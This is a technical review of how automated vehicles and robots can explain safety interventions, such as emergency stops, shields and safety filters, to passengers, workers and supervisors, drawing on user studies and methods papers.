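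A German experiment came close to testing this by adding the contents one at a time. Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, asked 49 people online to imagine riding a driverless shuttle through Berlin to visit a friend. The participants were aged 20 to 69 and all had driving licences. They saw a picture of the shuttle stopped in front of a car blocking the road, then five versions of the screen inside the shuttle. All five showed a map of the route. The versions formed a series, each with more information about the stop than the previous one, but participants saw them in random order.

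After each version, participants answered four questions about how well they understood the system and could predict it. The table shows their average scores on a five-point scale.

| Version | What it added | Average score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the stop | 2.78 | |
| Low | A symbol and the words "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 | 0.61 |
| Medium | A request had gone to technical assistance | 3.56 | 0.17 |
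| High | The expected delay | 3.86 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | The next steps in resolving the stop | 4.13 | 0.27 |

The first step helped most, accounting for nearly half of the total increase of 1.35, and was the only single step that was statistically significant. Brandt and colleagues still suspect that understanding rises fairly steadily with each addition. The later additions probably did help a little, since the increases over two steps, from low to high and from medium to maximum, were significant. With 49 people, the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect of each addition separately.

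The experiment can't establish that the cause is the most useful thing to tell a passenger. The cause was always added first, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of getting any information at all. Adding "Expected delay: 4 minutes" first might have produced the same large increase. Testing this would require displays that each gave one piece of information or added the same pieces in different orders. None of the additions told passengers what to do or whether the shuttle was working properly, though passengers might have inferred from "Obstacle detected" that the problem was outside the vehicle.

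More information did not make the screen noticeably harder to use. Usability scores ranged from 4.29 with no information to 5.16 with the expected delay, and fell slightly to 5.06 when the next steps were added. Of these three scores, only 4.29 and 5.16 differed significantly. Participants showed no clear sign of overload, but they could look at each picture for as long as they liked and had nothing else to do. Other researchers have found that too much detail can make people anxious.

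The participants also rated the importance of various parts of the screen from one to seven, then rated them again while imagining they were late for an appointment. The ratings rose significantly for the current time (by 0.61), their arrival time (by 0.55) and the expected delay (by 0.24), but not for the obstacle symbol. This makes sense because a late passenger has to decide whether to warn somebody or get out and walk, and the obstacle affects that decision mainly through the delay it causes.

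These findings rest on still pictures, one imagined situation and participants' ratings of themselves. Everyone saw all five versions, so participants could probably guess what the researchers were testing, which may have exaggerated the differences. The scores measure only perceived understanding, because participants never had to predict what the shuttle would do.

### Moving from pictures to virtual reality

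In a follow-up study, *Towards User Transparency of a Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) put people inside a simulated shuttle. They point out that current German law requires an automated vehicle to come to a safe stop before a remote assistant intervenes, so passengers may experience many such stops in which nothing has gone seriously wrong. In some scenes, parked vehicles, construction sites or rescue operations blocked the road. Other scenes did not require an assistant, so that participants couldn't always tell when the shuttle would stop.

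In the poster *How Automated Driving Systems can show their behavior*, the 37 participants saw three displays explaining the shuttle's stop and a baseline with no added information. One display described the stop in text. Another drew the shuttle's possible paths in colour, with teal for active automation, yellow for a problem in the path, and grey for alternative paths that the assistant still had to evaluate. A passenger could therefore see both the cause of the stop and what might end it. The third display combined text and colours. It received the highest ratings, and the choice of display had a very large effect on perceived understanding (an effect size of 0.61, where 0.14 counts as large, compared with 0.30 in the online study).

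Participants also trusted the shuttle more when the display included a symbol for the remote operator. Perhaps they inferred from the symbol that somebody was dealing with the problem, or perhaps any sign of a human being is comforting in an empty vehicle. A later experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2026), in *Communicating Minimal Risk Maneuvers to Passengers in Highly Automated Vehicles*, presented information about a stop as text, as text with audio, or as text with audio and a human avatar. Trust and enjoyment increased with the richer versions. An avatar makes the delivery more personal but gives passengers no evidence that the shuttle is reliable.

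The type of display can also make little difference. In a virtual-reality study with 20 people, Colley (2021) compared four ways of visualising information for passengers of automated vehicles. All four increased trust and perceived safety compared with no visualisation, but there were hardly any significant differences between them. Ratings like these are good evidence that passengers want something on the screen when the vehicle stops, but much weaker evidence about which of the six contents it should show.

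### What robotaxi passengers ask for

People who have ridden in real driverless taxis are more specific about what they want to know. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 passengers in China, aged 19 to 29, and the research team took 22 rides. Many interviewees wanted the car to explain what was happening and why. One, nervous about being alone in a closed car, wanted to know what was ahead, why the car was responding as it did, and how many minutes would pass before it moved again. Another wanted to know why the car had stopped suddenly and then to have the option of a different route.

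The explanations they received were often useless. One passenger, who had taken 67 rides, said that the system sometimes described the traffic as "a bit complex", but always in the same words. Passengers can't learn what is different about a particular stop from a sentence that fits every stop, just as they can't learn it from knowing what an emergency brake is for.

Even telling users the specific, accurate cause may not be enough. One interviewee's robotaxi met another at a turn, and the two cars stood facing each other for perhaps ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing that there was a car ahead, which the passenger could already see. The passenger needed to know what would let the journey resume. They suspected that the other robotaxi was also waiting for the car ahead of it to move. If so, waiting was pointless and somebody had to intervene.

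Another passenger saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and did not know what it meant. She said a more nervous person could have found this quite scary. The message reported a fault but left out what a passenger needs to know, which is whether the car could still drive safely. If true, "One of four side sensors has failed; the car can finish this trip" would be longer but much less alarming.

One of the researchers urgently needed to know what to do during her own ride. The car was driving abnormally slowly, and she panicked and wanted to get out but could see no emergency button. Eventually she found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained the incident to her, then or later. Deng and He also found that a safety video told passengers to press an emergency button to release the door, while the sign on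 the door said to pull the handle twice.

Passengers can learn anything that does not depend on the particular event, such as how to open the door, before an intervention happens. One interviewee suggested teaching such things while passengers wait for the car. If a display has already covered the emergency controls, it has more room during an intervention to show the cause and the expected wait.

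Some interviewees also wanted reassurance, which isn't on the list of six. One asked for explanations that were "not so cold". Reassurance is reasonable when the situation is safe, but it can't replace the six items on the list. For example, "Don't worry, we're looking after you" would not have helped the passenger caught between two robotaxis.

*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recorded what passengers said during a ride, so it did not have to rely on their memory. Thirty first-time passengers rode through Guangzhou for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud and rating their trust every two minutes. Twelve gave reasons for a fall in trust, mainly that the car had not behaved as they expected. One called a lane change "very incomprehensible". Eleven described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, which often startled them.

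The car already had a screen showing the road users it had detected and its planned path. Several passengers found this reassuring, and one went back to watching it whenever traffic became complicated. But more than half of the 36 comments about the screen were negative. For example, it showed bicycles and tricycles identically, although they differ considerably in size, and some information appeared late. A passenger who checks the screen to see whether the car has detected a hazard may lose trust when the picture is wrong, even if the car's own data are more detailed.

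Thirteen of the 30 participants were interested in technical details, such as how the car recognises traffic lights, and one asked which mapping method it used. This seems to be curiosity about a new machine more than a need that arises when the car brakes. The participants were also young, with an average age of 25, and knew they were in a study.

### What people ask when they can ask anything

Researchers who design the displays also choose what they show, so they may overlook something that users want. Molaei and colleagues avoided this by letting people ask their own questions. Seventeen people watched 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen and then typed questions to the "car". A researcher secretly wrote the answers. Each person saw two uneventful drives, two near-crashes and two crashes, and the group asked more than 300 questions in total.

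| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Testing a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| The car's status and surroundings | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

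These categories do not match the six contents one to one, but most of the six appear among the questions. People asked why the car had changed lanes, whether it could continue the drive, how it would get out of the snow, and whether they should call for assistance. The shuttle experiment's displays did not cover faults or the user's own role, but people in this study asked about both without prompting.

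Many questions were about whether the car had behaved properly, so answering them requires a justification as well as an explanation. "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" is an objection, and the speed reading alone won't answer it. People rarely asked explicit "why not" or "what if" questions, but many of their complaints implied an alternative they thought the car should have chosen.

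Participants also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one. One asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind, and then asked whether that vehicle had been too close, whether there had been a collision, and whether the car could have used the right-hand lane. The set-up prompted some of these questions, because the videos showed only the view ahead and viewers couldn't feel an impact. Still, a real passenger facing forwards may know just as little about a vehicle approaching from behind.

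The videos came from a study of ordinary human drivers, so nobody was asking about a real safety mechanism. Crashes also made up a third of the videos, which must have increased the share of questions about damage and injuries. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often passengers would ask each kind of question after an emergency brake has worked, but better evidence of the range of things people want to know.

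### When people want nothing

The same participants had few or no questions about the uneventful drives. Most of Deng and He's interviewees likewise wanted explanations for unusual events, such as emergency braking, accidents or very long stops. At least one interviewee also wanted the car to announce routine lane changes and acceleration, as a navigation system announces turns.

Not every intervention needs an explanation. Some of Wang and colleagues' passengers said that they expected the sudden manoeuvres from a robotaxi and that their trust was unaffected. The need for an explanation seems to depend on whether the user is surprised. Passengers who can all see a child in the road don't need the message "Child ahead" when the car brakes hard, but they do need to know about a motorcycle hidden behind a lorry if the car brakes equally hard for that. As a rule of thumb, a designer could have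 the car explain an intervention when the cause is out of view, the braking is hard or the stop is long.

The trouble with this rule is that people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation they came up with themselves. A passenger who sees a pedestrian on the pavement as the car brakes will naturally assume it braked for the pedestrian. If it actually braked for a bag, the passenger has missed a false activation and has no reason to ask about it. A lack of questions shows that people are content, but they may still be wrong about what happened.

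Evidence also suggests that people do not always know what to ask. In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues showed videos of crashes and near-crashes to 83 people in four groups. One group only watched, the second also read a fixed account of the event, the third could question a language model, and the fourth had both the account and the model. The fourth group understood the events better than those who only watched and those who could only ask questions. This supports giving a short explanation automatically and then allowing follow-up questions.

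The result is less decisive than it looks. The fixed accounts and the quiz that measured understanding both came from the same expert descriptions of the videos, so people who had read an account had already seen some of the answers. The practical advice still seems sound, because a passenger who has just been thrown against a seat belt is unlikely to be better at asking questions than someone sitting at a computer.

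### Supervisors, drivers and workers

There is much less evidence for everyone else. For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) interviewed people in the nuclear sector. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, 16 stakeholders considered various scenarios and said what information they would want, and the researchers compared their answers with how people explain things to each other. This is the right way to find out what a robot's supervisors need. The rover in the waste store, however, is an example Luckcuck and colleagues constructed to illustrate their design, so its questions are plausible but don't come from interviews.

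Luckcuck and colleagues argue that even in normal operation, too much detail could delay an operator's decisions at a critical moment. They also suggest adapting an explanation to the role of the person who asks. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports that one director expected operators of an industrial system to ask for fewer explanations as it became more autonomous, but process engineers to always want detailed ones. The director thought operators and team leaders would mostly care about the system's output in the situation at hand. The director was guessing about other people's needs, and the system wasn't a safety mechanism.

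Guidance from the University of York similarly distinguishes end users, who need explanations of individual decisions, from developers, who generally need to understand how the whole model works. Accident investigators also need the reasons for individual decisions, though presumably in much more detail than passengers do.

Drivers may not be able to see what made their car act. A car connected to roadside equipment or other vehicles can slow down for a hazard beyond the next bend, which puzzles a driver who sees only an empty road. In a doctoral thesis on explanations for drivers, Wiegand explored what drivers need in such cases and recommended ways to display the cause.

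The table below applies the six contents to the people who may be involved in an intervention. "Evidence" means people in a study asked for the information or reported understanding more when they had it. "Argument" means the entry follows from the person's role. The driver's column excludes experiments on driving performance, which test whether explanations help drivers respond.

| Content | Driver who may have to act | Passenger | Remote supervisor | Co-worker or bystander |
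|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | Yes, briefly, especially if it is out of view (argument) | Yes (evidence) | Yes, with a way to check it (weak evidence) | Mainly if they caused it, e.g. by standing too close (argument) |
| What the system is doing now | Yes, including who has control (argument) | Yes (evidence) | Yes (argument) | Yes, especially whether it may move (argument) |
| What the user must do | Yes, before anything else (argument) | Yes, even if it is nothing (evidence) | Yes: confirm, overrule or suggest a route (argument) | Yes: keep clear or carry on (argument) |
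| How long it will last | Rarely, if the braking lasts a second or two (argument) | Yes, especially when late (evidence) | Yes, to decide which machine needs help first (argument) | Yes, before starting work nearby (argument) |
| What would let the task resume | Yes, after a complete stop (argument) | Probably (weak evidence) | Yes, since they may have to provide it (argument) | Yes, if they can remove the obstacle (argument) |
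| Whether anything is broken | Yes, if it affects what they can rely on (argument) | Yes, with what it means for the trip (evidence) | Yes (argument) | Yes, if the machine may behave unpredictably (argument) |

Only one of the supervisor's entries has evidence behind it, which comes from the four ship's officers who found explanations and alternatives useful for judging a proposed manoeuvre. The passenger's entry on resuming the task is weak because the last step in the shuttle experiment was not significant by itself, and the case of the two robotaxis facing each other is a single anecdote.

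People in different roles may need quite different messages about the same stop. The assistant who helps the shuttle past the van has to decide whether crossing the solid line is safe, so needs to see the line, the oncoming traffic and the route that the software rejected. The passenger can't use those details but would like to know that the wait is about four minutes. A technician standing beside the shuttle, the only one of the three who could be hurt by not being warned, needs to know that the shuttle could start moving as soon as the assistant approves the route.

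## How can an explanation be drawn from the safety mechanism itself?

A message such as "A van is blocking the lane" is faithful only if the van made the shuttle stop. Designers can ensure this by generating the message from the data the safety mechanism used, instead of guessing at a reason afterwards. This works well when the trigger condition tests something people understand, such as a distance, but so far it works badly when the trigger is a number produced by a neural network.

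The explanation software needs access to those data. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that a component will be hard to explain if it operates entirely separately from the parts that make decisions and build explanations. Engineers keep safety mechanisms separate for good reasons, so a one-way link is a sensible compromise. The mechanism records what it tested and did, and the explanation software can read the record but can't affect the mechanism. However, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that existing runtime monitors and backup controllers detect when a system breaks its limits but do not explain why it came close to them.

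### Turning a shield into readable rules

A shield is usually a huge table that lists the permitted actions for every state without reasons, so it is hard to explain even though engineers compute it from an explicit model and safety rule. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) presents a way to turn such a table into short explanations at three levels of detail.

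Their model is a Markov decision process, in which the world moves in steps and is always in one of a finite number of states, such as "the agent is at position 3 and the object is at position 7". At each step the agent takes an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The safety rule, such as "never touch the object", determines which states are unsafe.

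The method calculates two kinds of risk. The risk of a state s is the probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps if the agent does its best to avoid it:

risk(s, h) = minimum, over all policies, of P(rule broken within h steps of s)

A policy here is a complete plan that gives an action for every state. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average risk of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities:

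risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1), summed over every possible next state s′

Suppose driving forward on a slippery floor has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.01 and a 10% chance of leading to one with a risk of 0.4. The risk of driving forward is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049. An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold, ε, that a person sets in advance. The shield permits driving forward if ε is 0.05 and blocks it if ε is 0.04. The floor is equally slippery in both cases, so a full explanation of why the shield blocks the action has to mention the threshold.

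Rieder and colleagues then sort all states into four classes:

- In a safe state, every action is within the threshold, and the shield permits them all.
- In a critical state, some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it. The shield blocks the ones that exceed it.
- In a dangerous state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but every action exceeds the threshold. The shield permits only the least risky one.
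- In an unsafe state, the agent has already broken the rule, and the shield permits nothing.

Users would benefit from knowing whether a state is critical or dangerous, because the agent brakes for different reasons in each. In a critical state it brakes because braking is safe enough, whereas in a dangerous state it brakes because every other action is worse, and a collision may still follow.

In the paper's main example, an agent at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. The shield prevents the agent from keeping its speed, and a human operator asks why.

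| Level | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why is this state critical? | The object is between 3 and 10 metres away. |
| 2 | Which actions are allowed? | Only braking, because the object is less than 5 metres away. |
| 3 | What would follow from keeping speed? | The agent would move to position 5. Even if it braked from there, it would hit the object within two steps. |

The answers at Levels 1 and 2 come from decision trees, which classify a state through a series of yes-or-no tests. The Level 1 tree covers every state in the model, and the software keeps refining it until it classifies them all correctly. Each Level 2 tree covers only the states that end up at the same point in the Level 1 tree.

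Level 3 shows possible futures in which the blocked action leads to an unsafe state. The software assumes that the agent takes the blocked action once and the safest available action at every step after that. It lists the most likely of these futures until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. In another test, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it and slips 5% of the time. The shield blocks a move north from one square because the listed futures have a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. The total risk could be higher, since the list stops once it includes enough futures to explain the block.

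Level 1 alone would not have answered the operator's question, because an object 8 metres away also makes the state critical but would have allowed the agent to keep its speed. Level 2 gives the deciding condition, and with it the counterfactual that the agent could have kept its speed if the object had been more than 5 metres away. Level 3 partly justifies the rule by showing the collision that the 5-metre limit prevents. A trigger condition alone, such as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, gives no such reason.

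### How short are these explanations?

Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees for several tasks, including a simulated car on a motorway.

| Motorway scenario | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the Level 1 tree | Average nodes in a Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
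| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

(For the last scenario, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.)

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. Splitting the explanation into levels helps a lot in the hardest scenario, where the Level 1 tree is about a tenth the size of the single tree, but hardly at all when the car's speed is fixed.

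Tree size is also a questionable measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. A user who asks about one intervention needs only the tests on a single path through the tree, which is far fewer than 57. Whether the user understands those tests matters more. Some trees are small because an expert supplied elaborate quantities to test. On the motorway, for example, one such quantity is the distance the car would have left before breaking its 20-metre safety buffer if it accelerated. Rieder and colleagues report that another custom quantity would drastically shrink the largest tree, but the user would then have to understand that quantity.

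The explanations were not tested on users, and a user study is left for future work, so there is no evidence yet that the three levels help anybody predict what a shielded machine will do.

Computing the trees could also take too long. In the hardest scenario, a Level 2 tree took up to 3.6 seconds on average, while a car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 3 seconds. But each Level 2 tree covers a whole group of states, so engineers could probably compute the trees before the journey and look up the right one when needed.

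An explanation drawn from the trees can be poor even though the trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. On the frozen lake, the software could use tests on the agent's coordinates or on its distance from the nearest hole. "You can't go north because you are at (6, 7)" might match the shield perfectly but tell the user nothing about any other square. The trees also contain any false assumption in the model, such as that an object ahead is standing still when it is rolling towards the agent.

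A shield may also act on where things could be rather than where the sensors last located them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle delayed observations. If a cyclist moves at 5 metres per second and the last reading is half a second old, the cyclist could be 2.5 metres from the recorded position. A passenger who hears only the recorded distance may reasonably think the car braked too early.

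Finally, a list of permitted actions doesn't show whether the shield changed anything. The agent in the example may have been about to brake anyway. To detect an intervention, the software also needs the action the agent would have taken without the shield.

### Answering questions from a decision trace

A decision trace records the circumstances of an intervention as it happens, so nobody has to reconstruct them later. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that robots on building sites answer workers' questions directly from such a record.

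The robot continuously updates a safety state with four parts, written S = ⟨H, R, E, P⟩. H describes the people nearby, including their positions and directions of movement. R describes the robot, including its speed and load. E describes the surroundings, such as anything that blocks the robot's view. P contains the current safety limits, such as the minimum distance from a worker.

The safety mechanism checks the state against these limits and forms a set, C, of active constraints, which are those whose trigger conditions are currently met. If C is empty, the robot continues its task. Otherwise, the mechanism substitutes a safer action, such as stopping. The decision trace is D = {S, u, C}, where u is the action.

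Each kind of question uses the trace differently:

- For "Why did you stop?", the software looks in C for the constraint that triggered the stop.
- For "Why didn't you continue lifting?", it considers lifting as an alternative and reports which limit that would have broken.
- For "What if I step back?", it makes a hypothetical copy of the safety state, changes the worker's position, and works out which constraints would still be active.

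The limits in P stay fixed, so a worker can explore alternatives but can't get the robot to relax a safety rule. Xu and colleagues expect the method to be fast enough for live use because most of the information is already in the trace.

In their example, a robot is carrying a steel beam across a building site when a forklift blocks its view. Its visibility confidence, a score for how reliably it can sense its surroundings, falls to 0.52, below the threshold of 0.6, so the robot slows down. If a worker asks why, it answers that its sensing confidence has dropped below the safe threshold. This answer is faithful, but the worker can do little with it. In a longer version of the dialogue, the worker asks whether the forklift near the column was responsible, and the robot confirms it. This is much more useful because someone can move the forklift. The safety rule tests only the visibility score,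 so the software can faithfully confirm the cause only if the trace also records what lowered the score.

The same dialogue shows how a "what if" answer can depend on a hidden rule. The worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift, and the robot agrees if the worker stays within one metre of its right side. But elsewhere in the paper, the robot must stop for a worker at 1.5 metres. Presumably a different limit applies when someone is guiding the robot, but the worker is never told this. The paper also doesn't explain how walking beside the robot solves the visibility problem.

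The trace also has room for only one action. Xu and colleagues use the symbol u both for the action the task controller proposes and for the one the robot takes. A trace meant to explain interventions should store both actions.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the method only in a simulated example with a small set of hand-written rules. They did not test it on users, so we don't know whether workers would ask these questions on a noisy site or understand the answers.

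### Two reasons to stop at once

Naming a single cause can mislead people even when the cause is real. Suppose a worker is 1.2 metres from the same robot, inside the 1.5-metre limit, while the forklift keeps visibility at 0.52, so both constraints are active. The limits in this invented case work as follows:

| Worker's distance | Visibility | Active constraints | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
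| 1.2 m | 0.52 | Distance and visibility | Stops |
| 2.0 m | 0.52 | Visibility | Pauses |
| 1.2 m | 0.75 | Distance | Stops |
| 2.0 m | 0.75 | None | Continues |

The robot says, "I stopped because you are less than 1.5 metres away." The worker steps back to 2 metres, and the robot switches internally from "stop" to "pause" but looks the same from outside. The worker may conclude that the robot is broken, or that 2 metres isn't far enough. They might even walk up to it to see what is wrong, and be standing next to it when the forklift leaves.

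Xu and colleagues' prototype uses a priority order to choose an action when several constraints are active. A robot can only do one thing at a time, so this makes sense for control, but an explanation doesn't have to follow the same order. The trace already contains all the active constraints. If the worker had asked, "What if I step back?", the software could have used them to determine that the robot would stay where it was.

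Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) precisely define two kinds of explanation in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. They studied crashes of simulated cars on tracks full of obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that would cause the same crash even if all the others were gone. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal would prevent that crash. A set is minimal if it contains no unnecessary obstacles.

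In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 formed a sufficient explanation, and so did obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were still there. Removing both 1 and 3 prevented it.

The robot on the building site is a simpler example of the same problem. Either constraint is sufficient to keep it still, so the only necessary explanation for the standstill is the two together. Yaacov and colleagues also measure a factor's degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes it. Here each constraint has a responsibility of one half. An engineer needs to know only one of the constraints to reproduce the standstill, but a worker who wants the robot to move needs to know both.

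The right answer still depends on the question. If the worker asks why the robot stopped instead of pausing, the distance is a complete answer, since poor visibility alone leads to a pause. If the worker asks why it isn't moving, the software should give both causes. "Why did you stop?" could mean either, but a worker standing in front of a motionless robot probably wants to know how to get it moving again.

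Finding a necessary explanation can take a lot of computation. On one track with 19 obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues' method needed 2,305 simulation runs, compared with 3,169 for an exhaustive search. But a robot with three constraints has only eight combinations to check, and checking them requires no simulation. Saving computation therefore doesn't justify naming only one cause when the mechanism is this simple.

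A better message would be, "I'm waiting because you are too close and a forklift is blocking my view. I'll continue when you are at least 1.5 metres away and I can see clearly." With five or six active constraints, such a message would become too long, so the designer might list the constraints the worker can change first and mention that there are others. When a worker asks why the robot is still waiting, the software should use the current trace, because the trace from the moment the robot stopped may list a worker who has since left.

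### Filters that calculate a margin

Many safety mechanisms calculate how close the machine is to a state from which no action can keep it safe, and intervene when this margin gets too small. Two common methods are Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions. Whether the values they compute can serve as explanations depends on what those values measure.

Reachability analysis works backwards from failures to find the states in which failure has become unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the standard equation:

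V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a)}

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur if the machine takes the safest possible actions from now on. If V(s) is negative, the machine will fail whatever it does.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead and braking is the car's only way of avoiding a collision, V is 20 − 15 = 5 metres. Because ℓ is a distance in metres, this value gives a clear and faithful explanation: "Even with full braking, the car would have stopped only 5 metres from the obstacle."

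A control barrier function is also positive inside the safe set, but its exact value may mean very little. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) shows that the values inside the safe set can change arbitrarily while the function remains valid and describes the same set. For example, an engineer could replace each positive value h with h + h². A value of 1 would become 2 and a value of 5 would become 30, but zero would still mark the same boundary. If a display presented these values as a safety score, the score would depend on the engineer's choice of formula as much as on the danger.

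Lin and colleagues propose measuring how much of its control authority a machine needs to stay safe, which doesn't depend on the choice of barrier function. They intend the measure to help engineers redesign actuators or safe sets, but something similar might suit users. The car above must brake at 15²/(2 × 20) = 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is 75% of its maximum. The message "Stopping in time now takes three quarters of the car's braking power" is easy to understand and also doesn't depend on the barrier function.

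When a filter of this kind looks for the safe command closest to the requested one, the calculation can also show which constraint determined the result. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a constraint's Lagrange multiplier measures how much the best achievable result would change if the constraint moved slightly. Suppose the earlier filter braked at 4 metres per second squared because a pedestrian's safety required at least that much, while a cyclist's required only 3. The pedestrian's constraint has a positive multiplier, and the cyclist's has a multiplier of zero because making it slightly stricter would not change the braking.

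An explanation based on the multipliers would therefore name only the pedestrian. This explains why the car braked at 4 instead of 3, but not why it braked at all, since it would have braked at 3 without the pedestrian. As with the robot on the building site, designers should report every constraint that on its own would have changed the command.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) contrasts filters that switch abruptly to a fallback with filters that adjust commands gradually. Gradual filters leave no clear moment to explain. For example, *From Words to Safety* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, uses a blending rule that permits an action only if the safety score V falls by no more than γV, where γ is a fixed fraction. If γ is 0.2, the score may fall by 1 when V is 5, but by only 0.1 when V is 0.5. The restriction tightens smoothly, so the filter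 may start adjusting commands long before danger is close.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) applies a human-centred safety filter to motorsport, where a driver shares control with the machine. Gradual intervention is more comfortable, but the question "Why did it intervene just then?" may then have no good answer. The software could instead record the gap between the requested and executed commands over time, and explain any period when the gap was large. A message such as "For the last three seconds, the car has been steering less sharply than you asked" would at least let the driver know that a safety mechanism is acting.

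### When the trigger has no plain meaning

Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of distances and speeds. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 sequences of the robot moving, 150 of which showed it picking up the bag and spilling sweets, and labelled the failures by hand instead of writing a rule about the angle of the bag or the speed of the arm.

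A neural network called a world model turns the camera images into a latent state, a list of about 98,000 numbers, and predicts how each action will change that state. A second network classifies latent states as failures or not, and a third estimates V, the reachability value. Before the robot carries out a command, the filter predicts the next latent state and calculates its V. If V is 0.3 or lower, the filter overrides the command.

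When a person controlling the arm remotely lifted the bag sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement and kept the sweets inside. It slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by the open end. In a simulated driving task, a similar filter kept the vehicle safe from 240 of 250 starting states where safety was possible.

Suppose the person asks why the arm stopped. "The predicted value was below 0.3" is a faithful mechanistic explanation but useless. The threshold has no unit, and although it should be zero in theory, engineers raise it to allow for errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for another task. "To avoid spilling the Skittles" is a teleological explanation, but it fits every activation. People would like to hear "You were lifting the closed end too fast." That describes the scene well, but no part of the filter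 explicitly tests which end the person is holding, so the designer can't simply read this reason from a trace.

The value may not even indicate how close the danger is. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows that when a classifier defines failure, the values tend to saturate and then jump. A warning display based on them might stay green until just before the override.

Sometimes the true cause of an intervention lies in the training data rather than the scene. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a simulated vehicle that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classed states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn, although the vehicle could turn right. A designer explaining such an intervention would have to say that the training data contained no right turns, which no record of the sensor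 readings would show.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports an even clearer case of a tempting but false explanation. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a block that was visible in the camera images, and a filter braked the ball when it classified an action as unsafe. The experiment used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action led to a collision in one scene and was safe in the other.

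A filter that used the planner's own latent state made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, blocking the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. When the ball stopped in front of the block, the filter would also have stopped it with the block elsewhere. The block was therefore not the reason the ball stopped, although anyone watching would naturally think it was.

The filter's overall safety figures did not show this. Mootz and colleagues had set its threshold to allow about 2% of unsafe actions, and it did, but it allowed 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. When they trained a separate network to represent safety, the resulting filter distinguished 86% of the pairs and allowed only 3% of the block collisions. It also blocked about half as many safe actions as the first one. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest that a filter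 designed to represent the hazard can be easier to explain and more accurate.

A useful test for any explanation of a learned filter is to move the supposed cause and check whether the decision changes. The test requires no understanding of the latent state, and a designer could run it in simulation before allowing a robot to say "because of the block". If the decision changes, the block affects it, but the test doesn't show which feature of the block matters, and the filter might be reacting to its colour, for example.

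Other techniques could help, though researchers developed most of them for other purposes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets a person state the constraint in words, so the software can at least name the rule it was enforcing. The researchers also tested whether the filter treats a forbidden object differently from a harmless one, because naming a rule would be misleading if the filter avoided everything. *AnySafe* (2025) takes the constraint as an image, which the robot could show to the user as an example of what it was avoiding. Neither technique identifies what made the filter act at a particular moment.

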